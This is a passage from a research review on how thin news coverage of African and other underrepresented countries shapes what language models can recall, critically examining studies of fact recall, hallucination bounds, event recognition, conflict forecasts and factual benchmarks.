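Blocking crawlers mostly affects recent news. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti estimate that domains that now refuse Common Crawl supplied more than 20 per cent of the tokens collected before 2024 in FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb. Those older copies are still in the corpus, along with any imbalance they had. Counts of robots.txt files may understate the blocking. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, announced that it would block AI crawlers by default. A small site that uses Cloudflare could therefore block them without editing its robots.txt file.

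Publishers that block crawlers can still supply training data through licensing deals. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that *The Washington Post*, *Bild*, *Le Monde* and several others allow OpenAI's crawlers but block its competitors', which they attribute to licensing agreements. All the publishers they name are in Europe or the United States. If such deals mostly go to publishers in the North, the news that disappears from Common Crawl may still be in commercial models' training data, and the South's gain in share may exist only in open corpora.

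Outsiders cannot check this, because the leading developers do not publish their training corpora. *Alignment Debt* (2025) notes that newer proprietary models lack the kind of disclosure that came with earlier ones, and *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen, Sewunetie and colleagues, 2025) found no clear documentation even of which languages GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 support. Common Crawl supplied 82 per cent of the raw tokens for GPT-3, so audits of open corpora were probably a fair guide to models of that generation. Today's developers also buy archives, run their own crawlers and generate synthetic text. An audit of FineWeb can show that a report from Bangui was available to them, but not whether any of them used it.

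## How the amount of coverage affects what a model recalls

A model can fail to recall a fact that is in its training corpus. How likely it is to recall the fact depends on how many documents state it and how much those documents differ. The experiments behind this finding mostly used trivia questions, invented biographies and Wikipedia. A few used news, but none measured how much a country's news coverage changes what a model can state about it.

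### More documents, more correct answers

*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models' answers to trivia questions with the number of relevant documents in the training data. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", the researchers counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM-176B, then one of the largest open models, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when about ten documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, and more than 55 per cent when ten thousand did. The counts are rough, since only a third of the 300 documents the researchers read contained enough to answer the question, and another 27 per cent contained something relevant.

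Questions about rare facts might just be harder, so Kandpal and colleagues made two checks. People who could read the relevant background text did best on the rarest questions, so these were probably not harder. The researchers then trained a model with 4.8 billion weights on C4 twice. The second time, they removed the documents relevant to a sample of the questions, about 30 per cent of the corpus. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had lost many documents, while both did badly on questions that had lost only a few. The second model also trained for fewer steps, which may explain a little of the drop, but the experiment is still much better evidence than a correlation that the number of relevant documents affects what a model recalls.

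*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested one open model, OLMo-7B, throughout its training on 1,197 facts in 12 languages. In English, the model reached about 80 per cent accuracy after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved over the next 1.5 trillion. By the end, it was more likely to recall facts that appeared in more documents, with a correlation of 0.93 between the logarithm of a fact's document count and the probability of recall.

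The document count predicts recall of single facts less well. For each language, Liu and colleagues found the cut-off that best separated correct answers from wrong ones. It classified 60 to 84 per cent of facts correctly, depending on the language. In English the cut-off was 108 documents. Larger models probably need fewer, but the one or two accounts of the invented flood in Bambari would be far below that number.

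The model correctly recalled some facts that were rare in French, Spanish or Catalan, apparently because it had learned them from English. This transfer was limited, mostly involved names, and seemed to work best between languages that share an alphabet. Hausa and Swahili use the Latin alphabet, so they might also benefit, but Liu and colleagues did not test any language from sub-Saharan Africa.

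### Why different accounts help more than copies

Each time a fact appears in the training text, the training program adjusts the model's weights so that the model gives the fact a slightly higher probability. Later adjustments for other text partly undo this. *Facts in Stats* (2025) summarises experiments in which researchers inserted invented facts during pretraining and observed many small gains that faded unless the fact appeared again.

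In a simple model of how the gaps between exposures to a fact affect learning, each exposure adds a gain g, and a fraction d of the accumulated gain survives until the next exposure. The total then levels off at g/(1 − d). If nine tenths survives, the total reaches 10g, but if one tenth survives, it reaches only about 1.1g. Training programs usually shuffle documents, so a fact that appears in thousands of them recurs after short gaps, while one that appears in two may be absent for most of training.

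A model's recall of a fact depends on how varied the wording is in its training data, as well as on how often the fact is repeated. Suppose the only sentence about a town's mayor says that she opened the new market on Tuesday. The model can learn to produce her name in that sentence without learning to produce it when a user asks who runs the town. If ten different sentences mention her, the main thing they share is the link between the town and her name, so learning that link improves the model's predictions on all ten. In an experiment with invented biographies by Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), adding paraphrases raised the share of facts a model could recall from 9.7 to 96.6 per cent.

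Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, tested this on more complicated material. They took 36 documents that OLMo-2 had not seen (computer science papers, American court opinions and medical case reports) and continued the model's training on different versions of them. Every version had the same number of tokens. In the test that most resembled ordinary pretraining, the 7-billion-weight model scored as follows on multiple-choice questions:

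| Training text | Facts stated in the document | Conclusions drawn from it |
|---|---|---|
| None of the documents | 34.3% | 41.3% |
| The original, repeated | 37.2% | 42.1% |
| The original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% |
| The same, plus a blog post, a textbook passage and a question-and-answer page | 40.3% | 49.2% |
| Only the blog posts, textbook passages and question-and-answer pages | 42.3% | 50.9% |

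Paraphrases added almost nothing here. Lee and colleagues found that paraphrases help mainly when training updates the model's weights after small batches of text, which may explain why earlier studies disagreed about them. New kinds of text helped more, even though they contained the tested answers less often than the originals did. A model with one billion weights gained little from these new texts, but the advantage grew with model size.

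If news works the same way, page counts overstate how much a model can learn about an event. A fire in Boston may produce a news report, a column, a court case, a Wikipedia article and a forum argument, while a fire in a Chadian town may produce twelve copies of one AFP report. Lee and colleagues did not test news, but their results suggest that the twelve copies would teach a model less than the same number of words in different genres.

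How a report refers to a place may matter too. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on a version of Wikipedia with every mention of a person, place or organisation marked, including indirect ones such as "the team". The models learned facts better from text that used explicit names. Local reporters often write "the governor" or "the market" because their readers know which one they mean, so a model may find it harder to learn from a local report than from an agency report that gives the names.

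Developers can update a model by continuing its pretraining on newer text, but this may help well-known places most. *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026) reports that the strongest predictor of whether a model learned new facts about a person or place was how often the name had appeared in its earlier training text. Models learned facts about frequent names and then partly forgot them. They learned little about rare names, and never learned some of the facts. The models were small, and some were trained by adjusting only a few added weights, so a full update by a large developer could work better.

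A more even corpus would help models recall rare names, but it could reduce the total number of facts they learn. In experiments with invented people, *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) found that models learned facts fastest when every person appeared equally often. But when training was too short to learn everything, models learned more facts in total from an uneven mix. A developer who wants the highest overall score on a test of facts therefore has some reason to keep the imbalance.

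### Facts that appear only once

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved a lower limit on how often a model will state falsehoods after pretraining, even if its training data contain no errors. It applies to arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can work out from other facts. With at least 99 per cent probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

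Here N is the number of training examples, and s is the number of questions answered exactly once in the data, divided by N. E is the smallest number of plausible wrong answers to any question, which for a birthday is 364. The last term, δ, measures the mismatch between the model's probabilities and the data, and ordinary pretraining keeps it small. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gave an earlier version of the result, which did not cover questions or the answer "I don't know".

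Suppose a corpus contains 100 million statements of the date of a local event, and 20 million of them concern events that appear nowhere else in it. Then s is 0.20, 2/E is about 0.005 and the third term is about 0.015. If δ is close to zero, the model will give a wrong date at least 18 per cent of the time. With one million statements and the same s, the third term rises to 0.118 and the lower limit on the error rate falls to about 8 per cent. With 10,000 statements the limit is below zero and places no constraint on the error rate. The theorem is therefore informative about large collections but much less useful for the few thousand articles that a small country might contribute.

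The errors come mainly from facts that do not appear at all. They need not concern facts that appear once, since a model could memorise all of those. The value s is an estimate, using a method Alan Turing devised, of how common the absent facts are. If a fifth of the examples in a large random sample concern events that came up only once, the next example drawn has about a one-in-five chance of concerning an event not in the sample.

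The theorem also assumes that users ask about things in the same proportions as the corpus mentions them. Chad surely comes up far more often in questions from people in N'Djamena than in a web corpus, so they would probably get more wrong answers than the formula suggests.

The limit applies to models with only pretraining. Post-training can teach a model to answer "I don't know", which does not count as an error. Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to teach this, because most tests give no credit for it. Of the ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine mark answers only as right or wrong, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

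### Facts that a model stores but cannot recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) show in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* that a model has often learned the rare facts it gets wrong, whereas earlier studies usually took a wrong answer as a sign that it had not. They tested 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the answer and asked it to continue the sentence or answer a question about it. To check whether it could recall the fact, they asked four ordinary questions, two of them in reverse ("Which band played its first show at this club?" instead of "Where did this band play its first show?"). The model had to get all four right in more than half of its attempts.

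The strongest of the 13 models, from the GPT-5 and Gemini 3 families, had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them when they had to answer immediately. The gap between storage and recall was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini-3-Pro had stored 99.5 per cent of facts from the most-viewed fifth of pages and 94.5 per cent of those from the least-viewed fifth. Of the facts it had stored, it recalled 84.6 per cent in the first group and 63.3 per cent in the second.

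When models wrote out intermediate reasoning before answering, they recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly. For Gemini-3-Pro, this helped most with obscure facts and cut the gap between popular and obscure facts from 21 points to 12.5. The models recovered far fewer of the facts they had not stored, so the reasoning probably helped them find facts rather than deduce them.

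These results suggest that Kandpal and colleagues were too pessimistic when they estimated that a model would need about a quadrillion weights to answer rare questions well. But the benchmark is an easier test than African news would be, because every fact in it comes from Wikipedia. Developers take care to include Wikipedia in their training data, and even an obscure page there is far more prominent than a paragraph on a Bangui radio station's website. A model may well have stored the name of a Central African president and have trouble recalling it, but it cannot recall the blocked drain in Bambari because nobody wrote about it.

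### Which news events models recognise

Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, tested models directly on news events. Their score, NameRank, is the share of 36 models that recognise a person, product or event without searching the web. They ask each model what it knows about the name and include a short description. For an event, the description gives only its type, place and date. A second model judges the answer, giving credit only for a correct, specific fact that nobody could guess from the question. Invented people and products scored close to zero.

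For the news test, Li and Shi chose 258 events from 2021 to 2023, spread across world regions and levels of public interest. They measured attention by counting views of each event's English Wikipedia article in its first year. Recognition rose steadily with the logarithm of attention. On average, 61 per cent of the models recognised an event in the least-viewed tenth (about 2,400 views each), and 95 per cent recognised one in the most-viewed tenth (about 3.3 million). Attention explained 39 per cent of the variation in recognition.

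Li and Shi then split attention into its peak, the number of views on the busiest day, and its duration, the year's total views divided by that peak. An article with 100,000 views in the year and 20,000 on its busiest day has a duration of five days. The peak mattered more, with a standardised coefficient of 0.13 against 0.04 for duration. Recognition was about 13 percentage points higher for an event whose peak was one standard deviation higher. Li and Shi attribute this to most documents about an event appearing at its climax, with few added while people continue to read about it.

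In the study, total attention alone explained 38.7 per cent of the variation, the same as peak and duration together. Doubling the peak therefore seems to have had about the same effect as doubling the duration, and the peak has the larger coefficient because the events differed much more in their peaks. The study is good evidence that total attention matters, but weak evidence that a short burst works better than steady interest with the same total.

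If a country makes the international news only during coups, epidemics and famines, models may recall little about it beyond those crises. This is a plausible inference from Li and Shi's comparison of events, but they did not test what the models could state about the countries where the events happened.

When events received equal attention, models recalled those in the Middle East and Africa no worse than those in the comparison group, "Anglo-America & Oceania" (a difference of 0.014, with a standard error of 0.035). They recalled events in South and Southeast Asia somewhat worse, by 0.068. The sample included only events with an English Wikipedia article that had at least 1,000 views. Many African events presumably never get such an article, so models may still know African news less well than American news.

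Wikipedia views also measure readers' interest, and only indirectly how much journalists wrote. Li and Shi tried counting news articles in GDELT, a worldwide news database, and got usable counts for 118 events. These counts explained only 9 per cent of the variation in recognition. Li and Shi attribute this to their search, which looked for each event's exact name and missed reports that worded it differently. In their data, the direct link between news volume and recognition is therefore weaker than the link in their headline result.

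Models may not recognise something with a large audience if little is written about it. Li and Shi's broader test included tuixue.online, a Chinese-language site that tracked appointments for American visas and had nearly a million users at its peak. Only 39 per cent of the models recognised it, fewer than recognised programming tools with far smaller audiences. People had told each other what the site did, usually without writing down its name. African radio may have a similar problem, since it has many listeners but leaves few documents.

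Coverage may also influence which countries a model mentions unprompted. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022), in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*, collected news from 22 countries and used it to find the internal units of three models that respond most to each of 67 countries. They strengthened one country's units at a time while the model continued phrases such as "However, in Spain", and linked the people, places and organisations in the output to countries. The models had learned some geography, since neighbouring countries tended to activate similar units. But in every language tested, the ten most-mentioned countries took up a larger share of the generated text than of the news, and about 11.5 per cent of the people, places and organisations in the output were American.

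Faisal and Anastasopoulos call this amplification, but they compared the output with their own sample of news rather than with the models' training data. They aimed for 100 sentences about each country, so their sample was more even than news usually is. The models may have reproduced the imbalance in their training data without adding to it. All three models were small (GPT-2, mGPT and a 560-million-parameter version of BLOOM), and today's models may behave differently.

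### Conflict coverage and conflict forecasts

Nemkova (2026), in *The Limits of LLM Forecasting*, connects the amount of news about a war with what models predict about it. The study covers 22 countries from January 2020 to February 2026 and measures coverage with a media attention ratio:

attention ratio = (average monthly news articles) / (average monthly conflict events)

The ratio is the number of English-language articles in GDELT about conflict in a country divided by the number of events there in ACLED, a project that records political violence and protests worldwide. Myanmar had the lowest ratio, at 0.29 articles per event, and Israel the highest, at 63.9, about 220 times as many. South Sudan had 1.02, Ukraine 4.21, Lebanon 6.51 and Iran 12.12. Seven countries had a ratio of two or less: Myanmar, Yemen and five in sub-Saharan Africa (Burkina Faso, the Central African Republic, the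 Democratic Republic of the Congo, Somalia and South Sudan).

The ratio measures articles per event, so a heavily reported war can have a modest one. Ukraine had more articles than any other country in the study, about 1.1 million, but it also had 266,664 events. A country with hardly any armed conflict can have a high ratio because it has few events, and Poland and Belarus are both in the most-covered group. ACLED relies partly on news reports and misses more events where there are few reporters, so the true ratios of the least-covered countries are probably even lower.

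Nemkova then asked Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o whether deaths in a country would rise by more than 30 per cent over their recent level in a given 30-day period. The test had 660 cases, 30 for each country, and deaths rose by that much in 132 of them. For comparison, Nemkova trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on eleven figures about recent violence, without identifying the country. The table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of predicted rises that happened with the share of actual rises that the method predicted. A perfect score is 1.

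| Method | Least covered (53 escalations in 210 cases) | Middle (74 in 330) | Most covered (5 in 120) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering "yes" every time | 0.403 | 0.366 | 0.080 | 0.333 |
| Logistic regression | 0.400 | 0.408 | 0.370 | 0.402 |
| Llama, country and dates only | 0.403 | 0.386 | 0.100 | 0.374 |
| GPT-4o, country and dates only | 0.323 | 0.356 | 0.000 | 0.333 |
| Llama with event counts | 0.342 | 0.212 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
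| GPT-4o with event counts | 0.167 | 0.165 | 0.188 | 0.168 |

Llama predicted an escalation in all 210 cases from the least-covered countries. GPT-4o predicted none in the 120 cases from the most-covered countries, so it missed the five that occurred. When Nemkova added the number of conflict events in three earlier months, both models got worse overall. Nemkova concludes that the models sort countries into categories instead of forecasting. Nemkova interprets this as an effect of unequal coverage in their training data, but acknowledges that the study cannot prove the cause.

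The study's design makes the first part of that conclusion almost unavoidable. In the main test, the models received only a country's name and the dates. The test cases run from September 2023 to February 2026, but Li and Shi date the end of Llama's training data to December 2023. For 26 of the 30 months, Llama therefore had no information to distinguish a calm month from a violent one, so giving the same answer every time was reasonable. The regression had recent death counts, including the baseline the study used to define an escalation. Its higher score shows that these counts, which the models did not receive, help predict future deaths.

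Llama's answers do not follow coverage closely either. Nemkova's results for each country imply that Llama gave the same answer for all 30 months in 18 of the 22 countries. It always answered "yes" for the seven least-covered countries, but also for Ukraine and for Israel, which had the highest ratio. It always answered "no" for Poland, Belarus, Mexico, Colombia and Lebanon. These answers seem to depend more on which countries Llama classes as at war than on how many articles each war received.

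The test with added evidence has a similar weakness. The models received counts of events, including protests, but had to predict deaths. The counts also ended before the period covered by the regression's figures. The effect of the evidence also varied by country. In Myanmar, which had only three escalations, it raised GPT-4o's score from 0.18 to 0.75 and Llama's from 0.18 to 0.50. Llama's score also rose in Burkina Faso and the Central African Republic. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo, both models' scores fell to zero.

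The results for the most-covered group depend on five escalations, four in Iran and one in Israel. Half of the group's cases come from Poland and Belarus, which had none. GPT-4o answered "no" every time, which was correct in 115 of the 120 cases, but its F1 score was zero because F1 doesn't count correct predictions of no escalation. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones that reason before answering may handle the numbers better.

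The gap in attention is a solid finding about English-language news, but the forecasts do not show that it causes worse predictions. A fairer test would give the models the same eleven figures as the regression, once with the country's name and once without. If adding the name made the forecasts worse mainly for countries with little coverage, Nemkova's explanation would be much more convincing.

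### Separating news from everything else

Countries with little news coverage usually differ from well-covered ones in other ways that could also affect a model's answers. Richer countries have more university websites, company reports and official statistics, as well as more newspapers. Countries with more internet users have more people writing about their towns on forums and in Wikipedia. A widely used language gives a country more text of every kind and makes questions easier for the model to handle. Press freedom affects both how much journalists publish and how reliable their reporting is. Any of these differences could produce a correlation between news coverage and correct answers.

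Topics that are common in one kind of text also tend to be common in others. Kandpal and colleagues compared how often the answers to their trivia questions appeared in five text collections, and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.91 between Wikipedia and the four web-based collections. If the same holds for countries, a country with little news coverage will usually have little Wikipedia coverage too, and an analyst will struggle to tell which shortage explains a gap in a model's knowledge.

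The usual remedy is a regression that controls for the other characteristics. Cai and colleagues used this approach to study what drives coverage, with data on 128 countries. Estimating how coverage affects a model's knowledge is harder, because coverage is itself closely tied to those characteristics. If income, language, internet use and press freedom together explain 90 per cent of the variation in news volume, the standard error of the estimated effect of news is about 3.2 times as large as if they explained none of it (1/√(1 − 0.9)). With 54 African countries, a real effect could easily go undetected.

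Controlling for too much is also a mistake. Wikipedia editors cite news reports, so news may affect a model partly through Wikipedia. An analyst who holds the amount of Wikipedia text constant removes that part of the effect and underestimates how much the reporting mattered.

An experiment could avoid these problems by changing the training data, as Kandpal and colleagues did for trivia. Researchers could take 40 countries, pair those with similar income, languages, internet use and press freedom, and randomly assign one country from each pair to group A and the other to group B. They would train one model without news about group A and a second without news about group B, replacing the missing news with other text so that both models trained on the same number of tokens. Each country's news would then be in one model's training data but not the other's, while its income, languages and press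 freedom stayed the same. The effect of the news would be the difference in accuracy on questions about a country with and without its news, averaged across countries, but no one appears to have run this experiment.

The hardest part would be finding the documents, because existing country labels for web corpora identify where a site is based, not what an article is about. The researchers would need a program to classify each page by whether it is news and which country it concerns. They would also have to decide whether to remove Wikipedia passages based on the deleted reports. Removing them would come closer to measuring the full effect of news, since leaving them in would capture only what news adds directly. Lee and colleagues found that a model with one billion weights gained little from varied accounts of the same facts, so an experiment on a very small model could miss much of the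 benefit of rich coverage.

A less expensive version would add news instead of removing it. Researchers could continue training an open model on new reports from randomly chosen towns, with one report for some towns, ten copies of one report for others, and ten reports by different journalists for the rest. This would directly test whether copies of an AFP story teach a model less than the same number of local accounts. Some of the towns should already be common in the model's original training data, because continued training seems to work poorly for rare names. Otherwise, a town might show no gain simply because its name was rare in that data.

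## Factual errors about African and other underrepresented countries

A language model can get a fact about Nigeria wrong because it has not learned the fact in any language, which is a knowledge effect. It can also answer correctly in English but wrongly in Yorùbá because it handles Yorùbá less well, which is a language effect. More text about Nigeria would mainly reduce the knowledge effect, and more text in Yorùbá the language effect. The size of each effect depends heavily on the kind of fact. One recent model correctly answered 98 per cent of questions about African politics but only 26 per cent of questions about official statistics.

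### Early evidence from World Bank figures

One of the first systematic comparisons came from Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*. They took 11 of the World Bank's indicators, such as population, unemployment and maternal mortality, and asked 20 models released in 2023 for the figures for about 200 countries. They measured each error as

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

where a is the model's answer and b is the World Bank's figure. If unemployment is 5 per cent and the model answers 8, the error is 3/8, or 0.375. An answer of twice the true figure and an answer of half of it both score 0.5, and no answer can score more than 1.

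The average error was 0.461 for Sub-Saharan Africa and 0.316 for North America. An error of 0.461 means that the model's answer and the correct figure differ by a factor of about 1.9, while an error of 0.316 means a factor of about 1.5. The World Bank counts only the United States, Canada and Bermuda as North America, but its much larger region of Europe and Central Asia had nearly the same average, at 0.321. Three quarters of the models had their highest error for Sub-Saharan Africa. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest errors were all low-income.

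Some of the gap may arise because the test measures errors in proportion to the figures involved. Many African countries emit very little carbon dioxide per person, and carbon emissions were among the indicators with the widest regional gaps. If the true figure is 0.1 tonnes per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5, but the same 0.1-tonne mistake for a country that emits 8 tonnes gives an error of about 0.01. Some figures are also easier to guess for rich countries. Nearly everyone in a rich country has electricity, so a model can answer "100 per cent" without having learned anything about that country.

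Moayeri and colleagues suspected that the training data caused the gap but did not test this. The World Bank publishes its figures for both poor and rich countries, and the models had probably seen some of them, since 650 answers mentioned the World Bank. Those answers were no more accurate than the rest. When one model could search the web, its average error fell from 0.416 to 0.231, and the gap between its best and worst income groups fell from 0.15 to 0.02. It could evidently use figures about poor countries once it had found them.

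### Well-known facts

Recent models rarely miss the most prominent facts about African countries. *NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on 6,689 English questions about all 54 African countries. The model answered 97.7 per cent of the politics questions and 95.8 per cent of the culture questions correctly. But the test had only about 12 politics questions per country, and they covered facts such as capitals and leaders, which any encyclopedia article on a country gives near the top. Local political reporting is mostly about smaller matters, such as a district's budget or the dismissal of a provincial governor. The politics score is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned what African journalists write about.

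Models do much worse when a question asks for a complete set of facts. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs by one artist that received a particular nomination. Answers were graded by F1 score, which falls with every wrong or missing item. Without extended reasoning, the best model, GPT-5.4, scored 36.5 per cent. Models did best on subjects from the Americas and Europe and worst on those from Africa and Asia.

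The ranking of continents is less reliable than the overall result. North America accounts for 78 per cent of the questions, which leaves about 2,000 for the rest of the world. The question writers chose popular subjects, and they may have picked more famous ones for some continents than for others. South America had some of the highest scores, which does not fit a simple divide between the Global North and the Global South. The reason for the wrong answers is clearer. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave nine models the Wikipedia page containing the answer, the models' scores rose by 34 to 65 points, so most of the errors came from failing to recall the facts.

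Results for other countries outside the West are also mixed. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, wrote multiple-choice questions in seven languages about nine countries, none of them African. The questions covered wars, leaders' birth years, national parks and UNESCO sites. Some models scored higher on India, China or Japan than on Germany or Spain. The models generally scored highest in English, and often answered questions about a country more accurately in English than in its main language.

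Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues seem to have found the opposite in *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry* (2025). They asked which country a person, city or landmark belongs to, in 13 languages including Swahili, which they paired with Kenya. Llama-3-70B was wrong 2.4 per cent of the time when the question was in the correct country's language, and 9.9 per cent of the time when it was in another language. In one example, several models placed the artist Rashed Al Shashai in Saudi Arabia when asked in Arabic, but not when asked in English or Swahili.

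The two results are compatible, because the 9.9 per cent is an average over many languages, including Thai and Nepali, and the models may have done much better in English alone. Guessing may also have helped, since a model that answers "Kenya" to every question in Swahili will be right whenever the answer is Kenya, even if it has learned nothing about the country. The Al Shashai example still illustrates a language effect, because the models produced the fact in one language but not in another.

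### Events

Questions about events are closer to what newsrooms produce. For *TiEBe*, Almeida, Bonás and colleagues (2025) downloaded the sources cited in Wikipedia's lists of notable events for each country and year. These were usually news articles, and a language model wrote questions about them. The resulting 17,370 English questions cover 22 countries and the world as a whole, with events from 2015 to April 2025. They tested nine models.

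For 12 of the 22 countries, accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the United States. The gap reached 41 points for countries such as the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Some questions covered events that happened after the models' training data ended, but when Almeida and colleagues counted only events before 2023, the widest gap was still 40 points. The African samples are small, though, with 562 questions about Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Congo together, compared with 3,228 about the United States. Only 31 of the English questions about the Congo concern events before 2023, so its score for that period could easily be off by ten points or more.

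Accuracy rose with the size of a country's economy (a rank correlation of 0.73) but had little to do with its population (0.15). Foreign editors similarly give more coverage to disasters in richer countries. The correlation does not show that news coverage is the cause, because rich countries have more text of every kind. But Li and Shi found that models recalled African events about as well as events in rich English-speaking countries when both had received equal attention on Wikipedia. Almeida and colleagues did not control for attention. Together, the two studies suggest that much of the gap comes from African events receiving less attention.

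The gap is probably wider for ordinary local news. The researchers had to leave out most African countries because Wikipedia lists too few events for them. Even in the three African countries they included, an event had to appear on Wikipedia with a source that was still online and accessible to their software. A flood that kills eleven people in Bambari would probably not qualify.

The researchers also translated the questions into the main languages of the 16 countries where English is not the main language. In ten of those countries, accuracy changed by less than three points. It fell sharply for Ethiopia in Amharic and for Papua New Guinea in Tok Pisin. A language model translated the questions, so poor translations may explain some of the drop. If most of the drop is real, Ethiopians who ask about their own country in Amharic get less accurate answers both because the models have learned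 less about Ethiopia and because they handle Amharic less well.

### Official statistics

Models do worst on official statistics. The main test by Afolabi and colleagues has 100 questions, most of them about demographic and health figures such as the fertility rate. Native speakers of Yorùbá, Igbo, Hausa and Nigerian Pidgin at Obafemi Awolowo University wrote the questions and translated them into English. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the United Kingdom and the United States in all five languages, for a total of 1,500 questions per model. They tested six large general-purpose models and two small ones adapted to African languages. Claude Opus 5, one of the six large models, also marked all the answers and accepted rounded figures. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across the eight models.

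| Country asked about | In English | In Nigerian Pidgin | In Hausa | In Igbo | In Yorùbá |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 20.1 | 17.5 | 15.1 | 13.2 | 11.2 |
| United Kingdom | 49.2 | 44.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 | 27.5 |
| United States | 50.2 | 44.2 | 35.1 | 33.5 | 26.6 |

In English, accuracy was about 30 points lower for Nigeria than for the UK and the US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points for Nigeria and by 22 to 24 points for the other two countries. Afolabi and colleagues conclude that missing knowledge about Nigeria affects accuracy more than the change of language does, because the 30-point gap is more than three times the 9-point drop.

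The two effects are closer in size when measured as a share of correct answers. Switching from English to Yorùbá reduced correct answers by 44 per cent for Nigeria, 44 per cent for the UK and 47 per cent for the US. The proportional loss was therefore about the same for all three countries, and the score on Nigeria fell by fewer points only because it started lower. In English, switching the country from the UK or the US to Nigeria reduced correct answers by about 60 per cent. The knowledge effect is still larger than the language effect, but not three times as large.

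The strongest models, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6, answered 66 to 79 per cent of the UK and US questions correctly in English but only 28 or 29 per cent of the Nigerian ones. The highest score on the Nigerian questions was 31 per cent, by GPT-5.6 in Igbo. On the UK and US questions, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 did almost as well in Nigerian languages as in English, while Qwen3 and Mistral Large 3 gave about two thirds fewer correct answers.

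Training a model on Nigerian languages did not teach it the figures either. N-ATLaS, a small model trained on about 200,000 examples each in Igbo, Hausa and Yorùbá, scored 15 per cent when tested on Nigeria in English and 6 per cent in Igbo. Its size limits what it can store, so a large model with the same extra training might do better.

Afolabi and colleagues also repeated the Nigerian questions in the four Nigerian languages but asked for answers in English. Accuracy rose by 1.9 points for Yorùbá and changed by less than one point for the others. The test shows that writing the answer in Yorùbá was not the main difficulty. It does not show that a model which fails on a question in Yorùbá does not know the fact, as Afolabi and colleagues infer, because the same models got more of these questions right when asked in English. The models may have misunderstood some questions, or failed to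 connect a question in Yorùbá with a fact they had learned in English.

A model that answers wrongly in all five languages may still have stored the fact. Calderon and colleagues found that models can recover many stored facts only by reasoning first, and the models here were instructed to reply with only the answer.

### Why models miss the Nigerian figures

The Nigerian result depends heavily on one document. The 2024 Nigeria Demographic and Health Survey supplied 81 of the 100 Nigerian answers, so a model that never learned from that report would fail on most of the test. The variance of an average over m related questions is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as large as over m unrelated ones, where ρ is the correlation between results on any two questions. If ρ is only 0.1, the factor for 81 questions is 9, so they carry as much information as nine unrelated questions. The models answered 8.6 per cent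 of the survey questions correctly, averaged over all five languages. They got 59.8 per cent on eleven questions about the statistical system itself, such as what an abbreviation stands for.

The survey's final report came out in 2025, which may have been too late for some models to have trained on it. Both small adapted models are based on Llama 3, which Meta released in April 2024. Leaving them out raises the English average for Nigeria only from 20.1 to 22.5 per cent, so they do not explain the gap. The researchers argue that the age of the figures doesn't matter, because the models did no better on figures from the 2006 census. But only three questions used that census, and the eight models gave 11 correct answers to them in 120 attempts.

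The British and American questions may also have been easier. An AI research assistant found those answers on the web, and the Nigerian authors checked them. Many pages probably repeat the figures that such an assistant can find. Eight of the British answers and nine of the American ones come from an international database on water and sanitation, and a model could guess some of these because nearly everyone in both countries has safe water. Even if a model guessed all of them correctly, that would explain no more than 9 of the 30 points.

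A shortage of online text about Nigeria could explain why the models did worse on it than on the UK and the US, although Afolabi and colleagues rule this out. They reason that if online prominence mattered, the models would have done better on the US than on the UK, because there is far more text about the US, yet they did equally well on both. This assumes that more text always helps, but recall improves little once a fact appears in enough documents. Suppose a model usually recalls a figure after seeing it in 100 documents, and a typical figure appears in 5,000 documents for the US, 1,000 for the UK and 20 for Nigeria. The model would then do equally well on the US and the UK and badly on Nigeria, solely because of the amount of text.

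The researchers attribute the result to the format of Nigerian figures, which are public but sit in tables inside PDF reports, while models learn mostly from prose. This is plausible, since FineWeb, for example, leaves out PDFs. But British and American statisticians also publish their figures in tables, so the difference may be how often someone repeats the figures in a sentence. If British newspapers report a new fertility rate on the day it appears and few Nigerian ones do, thin news coverage would be part of the cause. Nobody has checked how often Nigerian newspapers report the survey's figures, so the result is evidence that models lack Nigerian statistics, but not that a lack of news is the cause.

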